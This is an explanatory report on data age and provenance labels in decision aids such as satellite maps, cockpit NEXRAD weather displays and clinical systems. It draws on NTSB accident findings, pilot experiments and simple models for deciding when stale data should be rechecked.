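# Showing operators the age and origin of the data behind AI decision aids

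## What data age and provenance are, and why a label may fail

A decision aid is software that gives a person a recommendation, a warning or a picture of the situation to act on. Examples include an air traffic controller's radar display, a hospital system that warns doctors about drug orders, and software that gathers old reports for an intelligence analyst. The operator is the person who must decide with the aid's help. Operators usually see data that a sensor or another person recorded earlier, often somewhere else, and that several computers may have copied, combined and corrected since. If the data are old, the aid can give a wrong answer even when every part of it works as designed.

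An obvious and inexpensive remedy is an age label, which is any mark on the display that shows the operator how old the data are. It may also show where they came from. The label helps only if four conditions are met, and each can fail independently: the system holds the true age, the operator notices the label, the operator understands it, and there is still time to act differently because of it.

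### Data age and provenance

Suppose that on 1 December 2025 someone opens an online map to see whether a building stands on a plot of land. A satellite photographed the plot on 8 November 2023, the publisher released the current version of the map on 23 October 2025, and the person saved a copy of the picture that morning. The first date is the observation time, when the world was in the state that the data describe. The other two are processing times, when a system received, combined or republished the data. Data age is the time elapsed since observation, here a little over two years. Anyone who goes by the publication date will think the picture is less than six weeks old, and anyone who goes by the file date will think it was taken that day.

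Software engineers make the same distinction under other names. *The Dataflow Model*, a Google paper by Akidau, Bradshaw and colleagues on data streams that arrive out of order, lists ordering by "event time" among the things users of such data have come to need. In Apache Flink, a widely used stream-processing program, an hourly event-time window holds every record whose event happened in that hour, no matter when the record arrives. A reading taken at 9:50 that arrives at 10:20 still belongs in the window from 9:00 to 10:00.

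Data are stale when they are old enough that changes since their collection could alter the operator's decision. A 2023 picture of a building plot is probably stale for someone who wants to know whether the building is up, but it is good enough for someone who wants to know which side of the river the plot is on. Staleness depends on how fast the thing changes and on what the operator is about to do, so no fixed number of days can define it.

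Provenance is the record of where information came from and what people and systems did to it along the way. *PROV-Overview* (2013), published by the web standards consortium W3C, defines it as information about the "entities, activities, and people" involved in producing something, which can be used to judge its quality, reliability or trustworthiness. For the map image, that would include the satellite's owner, the date of the pass, whoever corrected the colours and the release in which the picture first appeared. A picture's age and the quality of its source can vary independently, so an excellent source may supply an out-of-date picture and an untrustworthy one may supply a recent picture.

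### From the observation to the screen

The satellite picture goes through several steps before it reaches the operator's screen, and the record of its age or origin can be lost at any of them.

A label can fail because nobody recorded the date of the original observation, and no later step can restore it. According to Google's *How images are collected*, the help page for Google Earth imagery, some providers supply little or no date information. Google then shows a range within which it is reasonably certain the image was taken, so "Summer 1995" might become 1 June to 30 September 1995. Google also warns that dates can be lost or wrong because of human error.

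Storing data adds more dates to it. Geeqie's *File date types*, a help page for an image viewer, lists four for a single picture: when the file's contents last changed, when its status last changed, when the camera took the photograph, and when somebody digitised it. The status date changes even if a user only alters who may read the file. If an archive scanned a 1943 aerial photograph last week, the file can have three dates from last week, and it won't record the year 1943 unless someone entered the original date.

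Images are then merged, so a map of a whole region is usually a mosaic of photographs from different days or months, blended to look like one. When the dates span a range, Google cautiously displays the oldest possible date, which can make a picture seem older than it is but not younger. Google Earth shows no date where two images meet or for three-dimensional views, which draw on aerial photographs from many dates.

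Esri, a maker of mapping software, keeps an archive called Wayback of past releases of its World Imagery map. In a support notice, Esri (2018) explained that the date on each release showed when the imagery was published, not when it was captured, and that a newer release could contain older imagery if this improved the map in another way. Esri has since added both dates to the archive's display.

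Even two dates may not be enough. The dates for the plot in the example come from *Is ESRI's World Imagery Wayback unreliable?*, a complaint that PanagiotisMallis posted on Esri's user forum. A construction site appeared in the releases from March 2022 to February 2025, the last of which used an image captured on 8 November 2023. The building had disappeared in the releases of September and October 2025, yet the app still gave 8 November 2023 as the capture date. This is one user's account, and there may be an innocent explanation. If it is accurate, the later releases give a precise date for the wrong picture, and even a careful reader of the label would be misled.

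A decision aid often goes further than a map and draws a conclusion from the image. For example, a program might examine the picture and return the sentence "no building on this plot". The program writes that sentence today, so its timestamp is new, and nothing in the wording shows that the photograph is from 2023. Dating the output is harder when a model combines many inputs, because the output no longer has a single age. The most useful figure may be the age of the oldest input that could have changed the answer, but a system can compute that only if the earlier steps kept the ages of the inputs.

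The last step is the screen, where a designer has to fit the remaining information about the data's age and origin into a small space. A label such as "Updated 11:00" could refer to when the data were collected or when the display was refreshed. According to *What is the refresh rate for satellite imagery*, a support page for the pilot app ForeFlight, new satellite images arrive every 30 minutes but are already 15 to 30 minutes old on arrival because of download, processing and distribution times. An image can be 45 to 60 minutes old before the next one replaces it. In one of the page's examples, the image that arrives at 11:00 is 22 minutes old, so a pilot who saw only the refresh time would take 22-minute-old clouds for the present ones. The app displays the image's age and adds an "Out of Date" message once imagery is more than 45 minutes old.

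### Deciding with too little time

Even if the right age reaches the screen, using it takes time. The person looking at the plot has to notice the date, think about how quickly building sites change, and perhaps look for a newer picture or telephone someone nearby. Time pressure exists when less time is available than the full check needs. It comes in degrees, and Maule and Summers (2016), in *The effects of time pressure on managerial decision making*, asked 220 experienced professionals to rate how far short the available time had fallen in a recent hurried decision.

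*Adaptive Strategy Selection in Decision Making* (Payne, Bettman and Johnson, 1986) describes three usual ways people respond to a deadline. They work faster, looking at the same items but spending less time on each. They skip some cues and keep the ones they think most important. Or they switch to a simpler rule, such as elimination by aspects, in which a person drops every option that falls short on the most important feature, then does the same with the next feature, until one option remains. Based on small experiments with students, Payne and colleagues suggest that people try these responses in roughly that order as the deadline tightens. The evidence for the order is weaker than the evidence for the responses themselves. Maule and Summers cite later work in which people who skipped more cues tended to speed up less, as if each person had settled on one way of coping. They also add two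 other responses, ignoring the deadline and falling back on habit.

Simplifying is often sensible. Payne and colleagues also ran a computer simulation in which ten rules chose among options with a cap on the number of elementary steps, such as reading a value or comparing two. They scored accuracy from 0, for a random choice, to 1, for the result of weighing everything. Elimination by aspects scored 0.69 without a cap and still scored 0.56 under the tightest cap, 50 steps, where it was the most accurate rule in three of the four kinds of problem. The thorough rule did far worse under that cap than without one, because it could run out of steps before looking at every option.

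The capture date of the picture affects how much weight the picture deserves, but it isn't evidence for or against a building on the plot. A decision rule that goes through the features of the options has no obvious place for such a cue, and an operator who is skipping the less important items may well skip the date early. This is an inference from how the rules work, not a finding about labels, but naval officers have made a similar mistake. Morrison, Kelly and colleagues (1996), in *Tactical decision making under stress (TADMUS) decision support system*, describe a US Navy programme that followed the shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes in 1988. In its baseline tests, experienced officers working through crowded and ambiguous scenarios sometimes judged an aircraft or ship by old intelligence data instead of by what the sensors showed. Some also kept their first assessment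 regardless of what came in later.

The aid itself can make this worse through automation bias, the tendency to let an aid's output replace one's own search for evidence. Someone who has already read "no building on this plot" has little reason to open the picture, let alone check its date. The bias leads to errors of commission, where the operator follows wrong advice, and errors of omission, where the operator misses a problem because the aid gave no warning. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments and found the bias in experts as well as novices. They concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it, so adding a label and telling staff to read it may not be enough.

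Designers want appropriate reliance, which under the strict standard stated by Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) means that a person follows the aid's recommendation if and only if it is correct. They add that people often follow recommendations too much or too little. An age label alone cannot meet this standard, because old data are frequently still true. The picture from 2023 is right about most of the plots in it, and a label that made people distrust every old picture would lead them to rely on the aid too little instead of too much.

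### What can happen to a label

Say the map now has a line of small type that reads "Image captured 8 November 2023". At least five things can happen.

- The person does not see it, because the plot is in the middle of the screen and the date is in a corner.
- The person sees it and makes no use of it. There may be no newer picture, or no time to look for one, or no obvious way to allow for two years of possible building work.
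- The person misreads it, for instance by taking it for the date of the map. Conventions differ enough to make this easy: on the time slider in Google Earth, a date means that the images come from that day or earlier.
- The person uses it correctly, which can mean looking for something fresher, or going ahead with the old picture because two years do not matter for the question at hand.
- The person takes it as a sign of quality. An exact date and a named source look like the work of a careful publisher, and trust in the picture goes up although nobody has considered what the date implies.

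The last of these, like a misreading, can leave the operator worse off than having no label. It is also plausible, because provenance exists partly to help people judge trustworthiness, a purpose stated in W3C's definition, and a hurried reader may mistake the presence of a record for a favourable judgement.

Noticing a label and changing a decision are therefore measured differently. Researchers can measure noticing with an eye tracker or by asking people afterwards how old the picture was. Measuring the effect on decisions requires comparing what people decide with and without the label, both when the data are stale and when they are still good. People notice the label in four of the five outcomes, but only one of those four is what the designer hoped for. Researchers also have to check whether the new decisions are better, since a misread label changes decisions too.

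The Navy study took both kinds of measurement. Observers noted once a minute whether the commanders were attending to the new display, and the commanders were doing so in 66% of the samples. Morrison and colleagues also had experts score what the teams did. With the display, the teams identified more of the critical contacts early and were more likely to take timely defensive action. The refined version of the display gives the age of each alert instead of the clock time, on the reasoning that officers care how old an alert is. But the eight teams used an earlier version, and the study could not separate the effects of the display's parts, so neither result is evidence about age labels specifically.

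### Time, staleness and fresh data in three kinds of work

Air traffic controllers often have seconds, at most a few minutes, to decide, and their data go out of date about as fast. An airliner at 480 knots moves 1.6 nautical miles in the twelve seconds or so between two sweeps of a long-range radar, about a third of the five miles that controllers commonly keep between aircraft en route. But fresh data normally arrive automatically with the next sweep, and the controller can call the pilot. Old data become dangerous mainly when updates lag or stop and the display still looks normal.

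In clinical decision support, the software that advises doctors and nurses, a single screen can mix data that go out of date at very different speeds. A potassium level may shift within hours and a body weight within weeks, while a blood group hardly ever changes. An allergy entered ten years ago may never have been right. The doctor may spend only seconds on an order, but can usually get fresh data by asking the patient, which takes a minute, or repeating a blood test, which takes perhaps an hour or more. In this setting, an age label can prompt the doctor to get newer data if the delay seems worth it.

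Intelligence analysts often have days or weeks to make an assessment, though the commander who acts on it may have minutes. The facts they rely on tend to stay true for years and then become false overnight, as when a new occupant moves into a building, and the old record does not change when that happens. Checking again may require waiting for a satellite pass or contacting a source when contact is dangerous, and sometimes it is impossible. The analyst can then only lower the confidence of the assessment and state how old the observation is, in a document that may pass through several more offices before anyone acts on it.

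## Finding the true age of the data and when it matters

Many pilots of small aircraft watch for storms on a cockpit screen or tablet that shows images from NEXRAD, the US network of ground-based weather radars. Each image is labeled with an age in minutes, but the weather it shows is always older than that. Because of this difference, storms have at times appeared several miles from their actual positions.

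### How the radar picture gets its age

A NEXRAD radar sweeps the sky at one angle after another, starting near the horizon. It commonly makes 14 sweeps in about four minutes in rain and five sweeps in ten minutes in clear air, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* on a crash in Texas in 2011. *Nulled NEXRAD Radar Latency Research* (Dumont, Kessinger and colleagues, 2022) gives five to six minutes as typical for a full set of sweeps. It adds that most systems wait for the full set before processing any of it, so the lowest sweep is already several minutes old when processing begins.

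A service provider then joins the images from many radars into one mosaic. The images reach the network at different times. According to Garmin's *NEXRAD (FIS-B)*, a page from a July 2026 manual for cockpit displays, the provider periodically compiles whatever images are available and labels the mosaic with a single time, the time it was compiled.

The finished mosaic waits to be broadcast. On FIS-B, the broadcast service of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a new regional mosaic becomes available every 5 minutes and a new national one every 15, according to the FAA's *Use of Flight Deck Displays of Digital Weather and Aeronautical Information* (2024). The cockpit display shows the mosaic's age as the current time minus the compilation time. This age includes the wait for the broadcast and the time the mosaic has been on the screen, but not any time before compilation.

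The age of a radar mosaic is counted from its compilation because it has one compilation time but many observation times. The radars are not synchronized, and each takes minutes to complete a scan. Bass, Maciejewski and Reeves, in *Weather Product Latency Versus Data Age Differences and Impacts on Aviation*, say that this makes it difficult to give the mosaic one representative age. They also say that users generally allow for the time since the stamp but think less about how old the data were when the provider stamped them.

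A hypothetical example shows how the gap grows. A radar begins its lowest sweep at 9:00 and finishes the set at 9:06. The data reach the provider at 9:07, just after it has compiled a mosaic, so they first appear in the next one, which is stamped 9:12. By then the lowest sweep is 12 minutes old. If a delay keeps newer data from this radar out of the 9:17 mosaic, the provider reuses the old data, which are now 17 minutes old, and the age indicator resets to zero. The NTSB says the providers' rules allow gaps of up to 15 minutes for satellite services and 20 for FIS-B, though it does not believe gaps that large are typical.

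### The accidents and the safety alert

A June 2012 NTSB safety alert about the age indicator, reposted by terrykohler on a pilots' forum, describes two fatal accidents.

On 25 March 2010 a medical helicopter crashed near Brownsville, Tennessee, as its pilot tried to get back to base ahead of a line of thunderstorms. All three people aboard died. About halfway through the flight, the display had received one radar image, marked about 1 minute old, but the weather in it was about 5 minutes old. The image showed the severe weather about 7 miles from the base when the storm was actually just crossing the base.

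In the second accident, on 19 December 2011, a Piper PA-32 broke up in flight near Bryan, Texas, while its pilot was steering around rain. All five people aboard died. The last three radar images were probably each labeled 1 minute old when they arrived, but the weather in them was about 6, 7 and almost 8 minutes old. In its final report, the NTSB matched the image timed 21:45 to a radar sweep and found a total delay of 8 minutes 22 seconds, of which the age indicator would have shown 1 minute. The display probably showed the aircraft clear of the rain when it was inside a very strong shower.

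The evidence that the wrong age contributed to the crash is stronger for Texas than for Tennessee. The NTSB named the Texas pilot's reliance on outdated radar information as a contributing factor. For the Tennessee helicopter crash, it gave the probable cause as the pilot's decision to fly into approaching bad weather and did not mention the display in that finding, according to the NTSB text reprinted in Aviation Accident Summaries' *Aviation Accident Summary ERA10MA188*.

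The Tennessee pilot also had a poor estimate of the storm's speed. Before take-off a colleague had put it at about 25 miles an hour, but the storm was moving at 61 knots, or 70 miles an hour. A storm 7 miles away arrives in about 17 minutes at the estimated speed and in 6 at the true one. Anyone who trusted both the label and the estimate would have expected the storm in about 16 minutes. Correcting only the age reduces that to 12 minutes, correcting only the speed reduces it to 5, and correcting both leaves 1. These figures are only illustrative, since the pilot may never have looked at the image, but they suggest that an accurate age label would have helped little without the storm's speed.

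The NTSB revised the alert in December 2015 and kept the warning of 15 to 20 minutes, according to AOPA, a US association of aircraft owners and pilots. Displays still count age the same way. Garmin's *Weather Product Age* defines it as the time since the provider compiled the product. The FAA tells pilots to assume that the weather is at least 7 to 8 minutes older than the time stamp, so pilots have to make the correction themselves when they may be busy flying through rain. The gaps listed in the alert ran from about 4 minutes to almost 7, so the FAA's figure is more a cautious allowance than a true minimum.

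Similar accidents have happened since. *The Crosscheck*, an Aviation Week column by a former NTSB investigator, describes a 2020 crash in Georgia in which the pilot headed for a gap in a line of storms, but the gap was no longer there. The display could have been 10 minutes old or more, and the NTSB found that the pilot had relied on outdated weather information. After a crash in 2023, investigators had a picture of the screen, which the flight instructor had posted to social media about 34 minutes before the crash. The radar image in it was about 10 minutes old, and the NTSB (2025) concluded that the instructor was probably unaware of the delay. That conclusion is an inference, and the instructor may have known about the delay and misjudged the storm anyway.

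### One age for many inputs

A mosaic is a simple case of a wider problem, which is how to give one age to a conclusion drawn from data of different ages. The safest rule is to report the age of the oldest input on which the conclusion depends. If the current time is T and the relevant inputs describe the world at times t₁ to tₙ, the age to report is

A = T − min(t₁, …, tₙ).

An input is relevant if a different but plausible value for it would have changed the conclusion.

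Suppose a program checks a route for storms and returns "route clear". It used a mosaic compiled 1 minute ago from the data of five radars. Those data are 2, 2, 3, 3 and 13 minutes old, and the 13-minute-old data cover the last stretch of the route. A "last updated" label would show 1 minute, and an average would show 4.6 minutes. The rule gives 13 minutes, which is the right figure for anyone about to fly that last stretch. A storm moving at 40 knots covers 3.1 nautical miles in 4.6 minutes and 8.7 nautical miles in 13 minutes.

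The average can also improve when the data that matters is no newer. If the program draws on five more radars with data 2 minutes old, the average drops to 3.3 minutes, but the last stretch is as uncertain as before. A "last updated" time is worse, because it resets whenever the program runs.

Counting only the relevant inputs also matters. If the route turned off before the last stretch, the fifth radar could not affect the answer, so the age to report would be 3 minutes. A label of 13 minutes would make the pilot doubt a sound result.

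The spread in this example is realistic. Bass and colleagues mapped the ages of the data in a mosaic from 7 December 2017 and found data 3 to 4 minutes old in central Louisiana and more than 13 minutes old around the point where Arkansas, Louisiana and Texas meet. Reeves, Tang and colleagues (2017) produced such maps in *Latency within mosaicked radar products and its effect on aviation operations* by giving every pixel the age of the radar returns behind it. A program can then check the pixels along a route and find the oldest data.

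Even a single reading may combine observations made at different times. At many US airports, an automatic station reports the wind as an average of the past two minutes and updates it once a minute. The FAA's *Overview of Aviation Weather Information* gives the delay as up to 3 minutes, which is how old the oldest observations in the average are just before the next update.

When one program's output becomes another's input, each program can pass on the oldest relevant observation time, and the next can compare it with those of its other inputs. If one relevant input has no observation time, the label can only give a minimum age, such as "at least 13 minutes old", because the undated input could be older than all the others.

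The rule works only when the inputs change at roughly the same pace. The route check, for example, also depends on a map of mountains, which might be two years old, and a label of "two years" would be useless to someone worried about thunderstorms. When the paces differ, the program has to compare each input's age with a limit suited to that input and show the age that matters most. Setting these limits requires estimating how much error a given age is likely to cause.

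### From age to error

For something that moves, the distance it has travelled since the observation is its speed multiplied by the age of the data.

| What is moving | Age of the data | Distance moved (nautical miles) |
|---|---|---|
| Storm at 40 knots | 1 minute | 0.7 |
| Storm at 40 knots | 8 minutes | 5.3 |
| Storm at 40 knots | 20 minutes | 13.3 |
| Aircraft at 480 knots | 12 seconds (one radar interval) | 1.6 |
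| Aircraft at 480 knots | 36 seconds (three missed returns) | 4.8 |

The first two rows are close to the Texas case, with an indicated age of 1 minute and a true age of about 8 minutes. A pilot who believed the label would have allowed for less than a mile of movement when more than five miles was needed.

Whether such a distance matters depends on the margin. AOPA's *NTSB warns of in-cockpit weather delays* repeats the advice to stay at least 20 nautical miles from thunderstorms. If the data are 20 minutes old, a storm moving towards the aircraft at 40 knots has already covered two thirds of that margin, and one moving at 61 knots, like the Tennessee storm, has covered all of it. For a controller who must keep aircraft 5 miles apart, three missed returns use up nearly all of the separation. Radar data half a minute old can therefore be stale for a controller but would make little difference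 to a pilot planning a route around distant storms.

Dividing the position error an operator can tolerate by the speed of the object being tracked gives an age limit for the data. If a pilot can tolerate an error of 2 nautical miles and a storm moves at 40 knots, the data become stale after 3 minutes.

These distances are the error only if the user treats the old position as the current one. A system that has the data's age and the direction of movement can shift the picture forward. Dumont and colleagues did this for storms and report errors of about 1.5 kilometres, or 0.8 nautical miles, over 15 minutes. Without the correction, the picture of a storm moving at 40 knots would be off by 10 nautical miles after the same time. The correction works less well when a storm grows, weakens or changes shape, and their attempt to model growth and decay did not improve the forecast. The Texas pilot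 flew into a shower that was still developing, so shifting the old picture might not have shown it.

The effect of data age also depends on how fast the weather changes. Reeves and colleagues found that the data in the mosaics were older on average in winter, when more radars use slow scanning patterns, but the likely errors were smaller because winter systems usually develop more slowly. An age limit based on summer storms would reject many good winter mosaics.

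### Facts that change suddenly

Other facts, such as which firm occupies a building, change all at once instead of drifting. For these facts, the useful quantity is the probability that one has changed since someone last checked it.

The simplest model assumes that the chance of a change is the same in every short period, whatever has happened before. If changes occur at an average rate of λ per year, the chance that the fact survives t years without one is exp(−λt), so

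P(changed) = 1 − exp(−λt).

With λ = 0.03 a year, the probability that a building has changed hands at least once is about 3% after one year, 14% after five and 26% after ten. The ten-year figure is a little less than ten times 3% because only a building's first change of hands counts.

A conclusion that depends on several such facts goes out of date faster than any one of them. If it needs ten independent facts, each a year old with λ = 0.03, the chance that at least one has changed is also 26%. The oldest-input rule would give an age of one year, which is accurate but makes the conclusion look safer than it is. A designer who knows the rates can add up λt for all the facts and show the resulting probability that something has changed, or at least use it to decide when to warn the operator.

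The assumption of a constant rate is often wrong in predictable ways. A tenant is more likely to leave when the lease ends, and a flood may empty a whole street in a day. After a flood, a record made the week before can be less reliable than a ten-year-old record from an undisturbed street.

### When fresh data are worth the wait

Suppose an operator can either act on the old record or first check whether it still holds. Acting at once risks a loss L if the fact has changed, so the expected loss is P × L. Checking costs C, which includes the delay as well as any money or effort. If a check would reveal the change in time to avoid the loss, it is worth making when

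P × L > C.

A courier firm, say, has a record of who occupies a building. A wasted delivery costs £40 and a telephone call to check costs £2, so the call pays once the probability of a change exceeds 2/40, or 5%. With λ = 0.03, this happens when the record is about 1.7 years old. If the parcel contains medicine and a failed delivery would cost £200, the call pays above 1%, which the record reaches after four months. The record and its rate of change are the same in both cases, and only the consequences of being wrong differ. In general the break-even age is

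t* = −ln(1 − C/L) / λ,

provided C is less than L. If checking costs as much as the loss it could prevent, it is never worth it, however old the record is.

Time pressure raises C. When a pilot has two minutes to choose a heading, waiting five minutes for the next radar picture may do more harm than any error in the present one. It may be better to ask a controller, whose radar picture is fresher, or to choose an action that is safe whether or not the storm has moved, such as turning away. L should include only the loss that the check can prevent. If the operator would do the same thing whatever the check showed, L is zero and there is nothing to gain from checking, even if C is also zero.

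Often nobody knows λ, the rate at which records change. One way to estimate it is to recheck a sample of old records and count the changes. The rate may be above zero even if none of the sampled records have changed. If 100 records are all still right when rechecked after a year, a rate of up to about 3% a year is still compatible with the result at the usual 95% level.

An exact value may not be necessary, though. The designer can work out the rate at which checking would break even and ask whether the true rate is likely to be above or below it. For the £2 call and the £40 delivery, the break-even rate for a ten-year-old record is about 0.5% a year. If the plausible range is 1% to 10%, the firm should call, whichever figure in the range is right. For a one-month-old record, the break-even rate is about 62% a year, well above that range, so the firm should skip the call. Between those ages,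 the answer can depend on the exact rate, which nobody knows. The system should then show the observation date without declaring the record fresh or stale, because either verdict would be a guess.

### Why one age limit fails for a whole screen

Hospital laboratories already use different time limits for different kinds of data. A minimum retesting interval is the shortest time after which it normally makes sense to repeat a test. The Institute of Biomedical Science's *Update for 'National minimum retesting intervals in pathology'* gives the definition used by the Royal College of Pathologists, in which the interval depends on the nature of the test and the clinical reason for ordering it. Black Country Pathology Services' *Minimum Retesting Intervals* says the intervals are meant to reduce repeat tests whose results are unlikely to change a patient's treatment. This is close to the refresh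 rule, since a new result that would not change the treatment avoids no loss.

The intervals vary widely. The North Midlands and Cheshire Pathology Service's *Biochemistry minimum retest intervals* sets 365 days for alpha-1-antitrypsin, a protein whose level depends heavily on a person's genes. It sets 27 days for angiotensin converting enzyme, which doctors measure in some inflammatory diseases, and 7 days for AFP, a protein they use to follow certain cancers. The laboratory rejects repeat requests that arrive sooner, with exemptions, and asks doctors who need an earlier repeat to talk to the biochemist on duty.

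If a screen marked any of the three results as stale after 7 days, it would flag an alpha-1-antitrypsin result 358 days before the laboratory would normally repeat the test. A 365-day limit would let an eleven-month-old AFP result pass as current. Any limit in between would cause both kinds of mistake, and a doctor who sees mostly needless flags has little reason to look closely at a valid one.

However, a retesting interval only marks the time before which a new test would probably be wasteful. An old result does not become wrong on the day the interval ends, so a designer who used these intervals for age warnings would still need to work out when relying on the old result becomes risky for a particular decision.

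Cockpit displays do have expiry times. The system that Garmin describes removes a NEXRAD picture after 30 minutes, an airport weather report after 90 and a map of cloud tops after 120. It shows the age in white for the first half of that time and in amber for the second. Separate limits are better than a single one, but this system starts counting the age too late. A radar picture can stay white until its indicated age reaches 15 minutes. The weather it shows may then be 22 minutes old, given the FAA's allowance of 7 to 8 minutes, and a 40-knot storm will have moved nearly 15 nautical miles.

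A single age limit can fail even for one type of data. In a support ticket published by Unidata, which distributes weather data, a user complained that radar sites kept appearing and disappearing on a national mosaic. The user suspected that the software was discarding valid data older than 5 minutes and asked for a limit of 12 minutes. The support staff had not yet found the cause, but the suspicion is plausible because a radar that takes 10 minutes to complete a clear-air scan would regularly exceed a 5-minute limit even when working normally.

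The right limit on the data's age can also depend on the person the data describe. South Tees Hospitals' *Minimum retesting intervals*, which covers microbiology tests, exempts certain high-risk groups from the rule that the laboratory rejects tests repeated too early. A program that applied only the standard interval would treat these patients' last results as current for too long.

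## What busy operators do with an age label

A correct age label is useful only if the operator reads it and understands what it implies. Radar pictures in small aircraft are a good test of this, because pilots look at them while flying, navigating and talking on the radio. In experiments for NASA and the FAA, researchers gave pilots a timestamped radar picture, warned them that it would be several minutes old, and asked them afterwards how they had used the timestamp. Some pilots had forgotten about the age or never looked at it. Others knew the age but misjudged how far the storm had moved since. A more conspicuous label might help pilots who forget the age, but it does not help those who know it and cannot work out how far the storm has moved.

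### A medical flight with an old radar picture

Yuchnovicz, Novacek and colleagues (2001), in *Use of a Data-Linked Weather Information Display and Effects on Pilot Navigation*, put 25 pilots through the same simulated flight, 13 with a weather display and 12 without. They included the extra pilot with a display in case they had to discard one who did not take the scenario seriously. All the pilots were qualified to fly on instruments, which the flight required because simulated cloud hid the view from shortly after take-off until just before landing.

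The pilots had to carry insulin from Newport News, Virginia, to a patient at Wallops Island, picking up a second medicine at Richmond on the way. Every pilot could get weather information by radio from controllers, weather briefers and recorded airport broadcasts. The display added radar images and airport weather reports. A new image arrived every 7 minutes and was already 7 minutes old, so the image on the screen was always between 7 and 14 minutes old. The researchers told the pilots this twice, and told them to compare the image's time stamp with the cockpit clock.

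That comparison gave the right answer, unlike the age indicator on real displays, so the simulator pilots had an accurate label when they made any mistakes.

The pilot had to make two decisions during the flight. At Richmond, a thunderstorm was moving towards the airport at about 40 knots. The researchers counted a decision as good if the pilot gave up the approach before its final stage and stayed at least 5 nautical miles from dangerous weather. A storm at that speed covers 4.7 nautical miles in 7 minutes and 9.3 in 14, so the delay alone could use up the 5-mile margin.

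The other decision came over Chesapeake Bay, on the way to Wallops Island. Two storms stood on either side of the direct route, with a tempting gap of 10 to 12 miles between them. They hardly moved, so an old picture was nearly as good as a new one. A good decision was to go around the whole area to the south, staying at least 10 nautical miles clear.

Yuchnovicz and colleagues designed the test to provoke mistakes. They tested 57 candidates for weather knowledge and appetite for risk, then chose pilots from the two ends of the combined scale. They also enlarged the storms in the recorded radar images. The results are therefore evidence of how such a display can mislead pilots, but a poor guide to how often it would on an ordinary flight.

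In a follow-up, *The Effect of Ownship Information and NexRad Resolution on Pilot Decision Making* (2001), Novacek, Burgess and colleagues sent 24 more pilots on the same flight. All had the display, which now also showed the aircraft's own position. Half saw the radar image in 4-kilometre squares, as before, and half in 8-kilometre squares.

| Equipment | Good decisions at Richmond | Good decisions on the way to Wallops Island |
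|---|---|---|
| No weather display | 6 of 12 | 11 of 12 |
| Display, no aircraft position, 4 km squares | 6 of 13 | 5 of 12 |
| Display with aircraft position, 4 km squares | 5 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| Display with aircraft position, 8 km squares | 9 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The large difference is in the last column. Nearly all the pilots without the display went around the storms over the bay, while most pilots with it did not. Yuchnovicz and colleagues found this difference statistically significant. An exact test, which suits such small groups better than the test they used, gives about a 3% probability of a difference at least this large arising by chance.

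This result suggests that the delay was not the main problem. The display did harm over the bay, where the age of the picture hardly mattered. At Richmond, where the storm was moving fast and a delay should have done the most harm, the pilots did about equally well with and without the display.

The researchers' first explanation was that pilots could not tell where they were on the map. About half of those with the original display overestimated their distance from the storms by a factor of two to four. The follow-up display showed the aircraft's position, but the decisions over the bay were no better, so this cannot be the whole explanation.

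The display may also have led pilots to rely less on better advice. All but one of the pilots without a display relied on air traffic control to guide them around the storms. Of the 12 pilots with the original display who flew on to Wallops Island, eight used it as their main source and also consulted the controller. The controller's radar image was current when it first appeared, while theirs was already 7 minutes old. For storms that stood still, this difference would have mattered less than the controller's help in planning a route, but the habit of preferring the display could be dangerous with a faster storm.

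### How the delay dropped out of mind

Evidence about the age label comes mainly from what the pilots said after landing. Many of those with the original display told Yuchnovicz and colleagues that they knew about the delay of 7 to 14 minutes at the start of the flight but soon began to treat the picture as live. Most did not work out the age consistently, and either ignored the delay or assumed it was always about the same, usually around 10 minutes. Many said they were too busy to subtract one time from another whenever they looked at the screen.

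The pilots' ratings are consistent with this. On a scale from 1 ("disagree") to 5 ("agree"), they gave an average of 2.42 to the statement that they had monitored the time stamp very regularly, and 4.38 to the statement that an advantage of the display was that it showed the current weather.

The second rating does not prove that they had forgotten the delay. Two pilots explained that 7 to 14 minutes was real time to them, compared with a preflight weather chart that might be hours old. Those two knew the age and judged it unimportant, which would have been right over the bay but wrong near Richmond, where the storm was moving fast.

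Pilots could also miss newer data when it arrived. The display marked each airport with a coloured symbol for cloud height and visibility, based on reports that could be an hour old. While the pilots were flying to Richmond, its symbol still indicated good conditions, although the cloud had come down too low for a landing. A special report later changed the symbol, but only one pilot noticed, and that pilot had already decided to leave for Wallops Island.

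In the follow-up experiment, more pilots seem to have used the time stamp. When Novacek and colleagues asked how they had determined the age of the weather information, 14 pilots said from the time stamp, six said they had assumed a fixed delay, and three said they had not determined it. The average rating for monitoring the stamp rose to 3.79. One plausible reason is that the pilots had some attention to spare because they no longer had to hunt for their own position. They also felt that the display added less to their workload, which fits this explanation.

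These answers probably overstate how often people read the stamp. The question implied that the pilot had determined the age somehow, and a pilot who looked once in an hour could truthfully give the same answer as one who looked every time. Neither experiment used an eye tracker, so nobody knows how often the pilots looked at the stamp or whether they looked just before a decision.

Even at face value, the extra attention to the stamp did not lead to obviously better decisions. With 4-kilometre squares, five of 12 pilots in the follow-up made a good decision at Richmond, compared with six of 13 in the first experiment. The groups are much too small to rule out a modest benefit. The ratings are averages for all 24 pilots in the follow-up, so they cannot be used to compare the decisions of pilots who read the stamp with those of pilots who did not.

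### The same display in a real aircraft

Pilots neglected the age stamp in a calmer setting too, so hurry may not be the whole explanation, although people do drop less important cues under a deadline. In *Graphical Weather Information System Evaluation*, Latorella and Chamberlain (2002) took 12 private pilots towards real thunderstorms, three at a time, in a NASA aircraft flown by a NASA test pilot. One of the three passengers used a similar weather display that also showed the aircraft's position, while the other two relied on the radio, either alone or with the view outside. Over three flights, everyone had a turn with the display.

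In place of the work of flying, the researchers had participants copy down reports from the cockpit, plot the aircraft's position on a chart and calculate its speed. But the participants did not have to control an aircraft in cloud, and they had just had a lesson on the display. The lesson included a test on finding the age of the weather data, and the researchers gave extra instruction to anyone who got something wrong.

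Half of the 12 participants did not recall using the age of the radar image during the flight, although on average the participants rated its visibility at about 90%. One pilot who had not used it rated its visibility at 97%, and later remembered that the information had been there and was annoyed at not having used it. Latorella and Chamberlain distinguish between information being visible and someone attending to it, which is the distinction that matters for a designer. This display would have passed a usability test of only whether people could find the age.

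The 12 participants also knew little about the delay. Seven were less than 50% confident that they knew the longest delay during their flight, and three of those seven put their confidence at zero. When asked how old they thought the weather information was, one said they had "assumed it was real-time". Another had not noticed the age but thought the picture was good enough to "thread the needle", or fly through a gap between storms.

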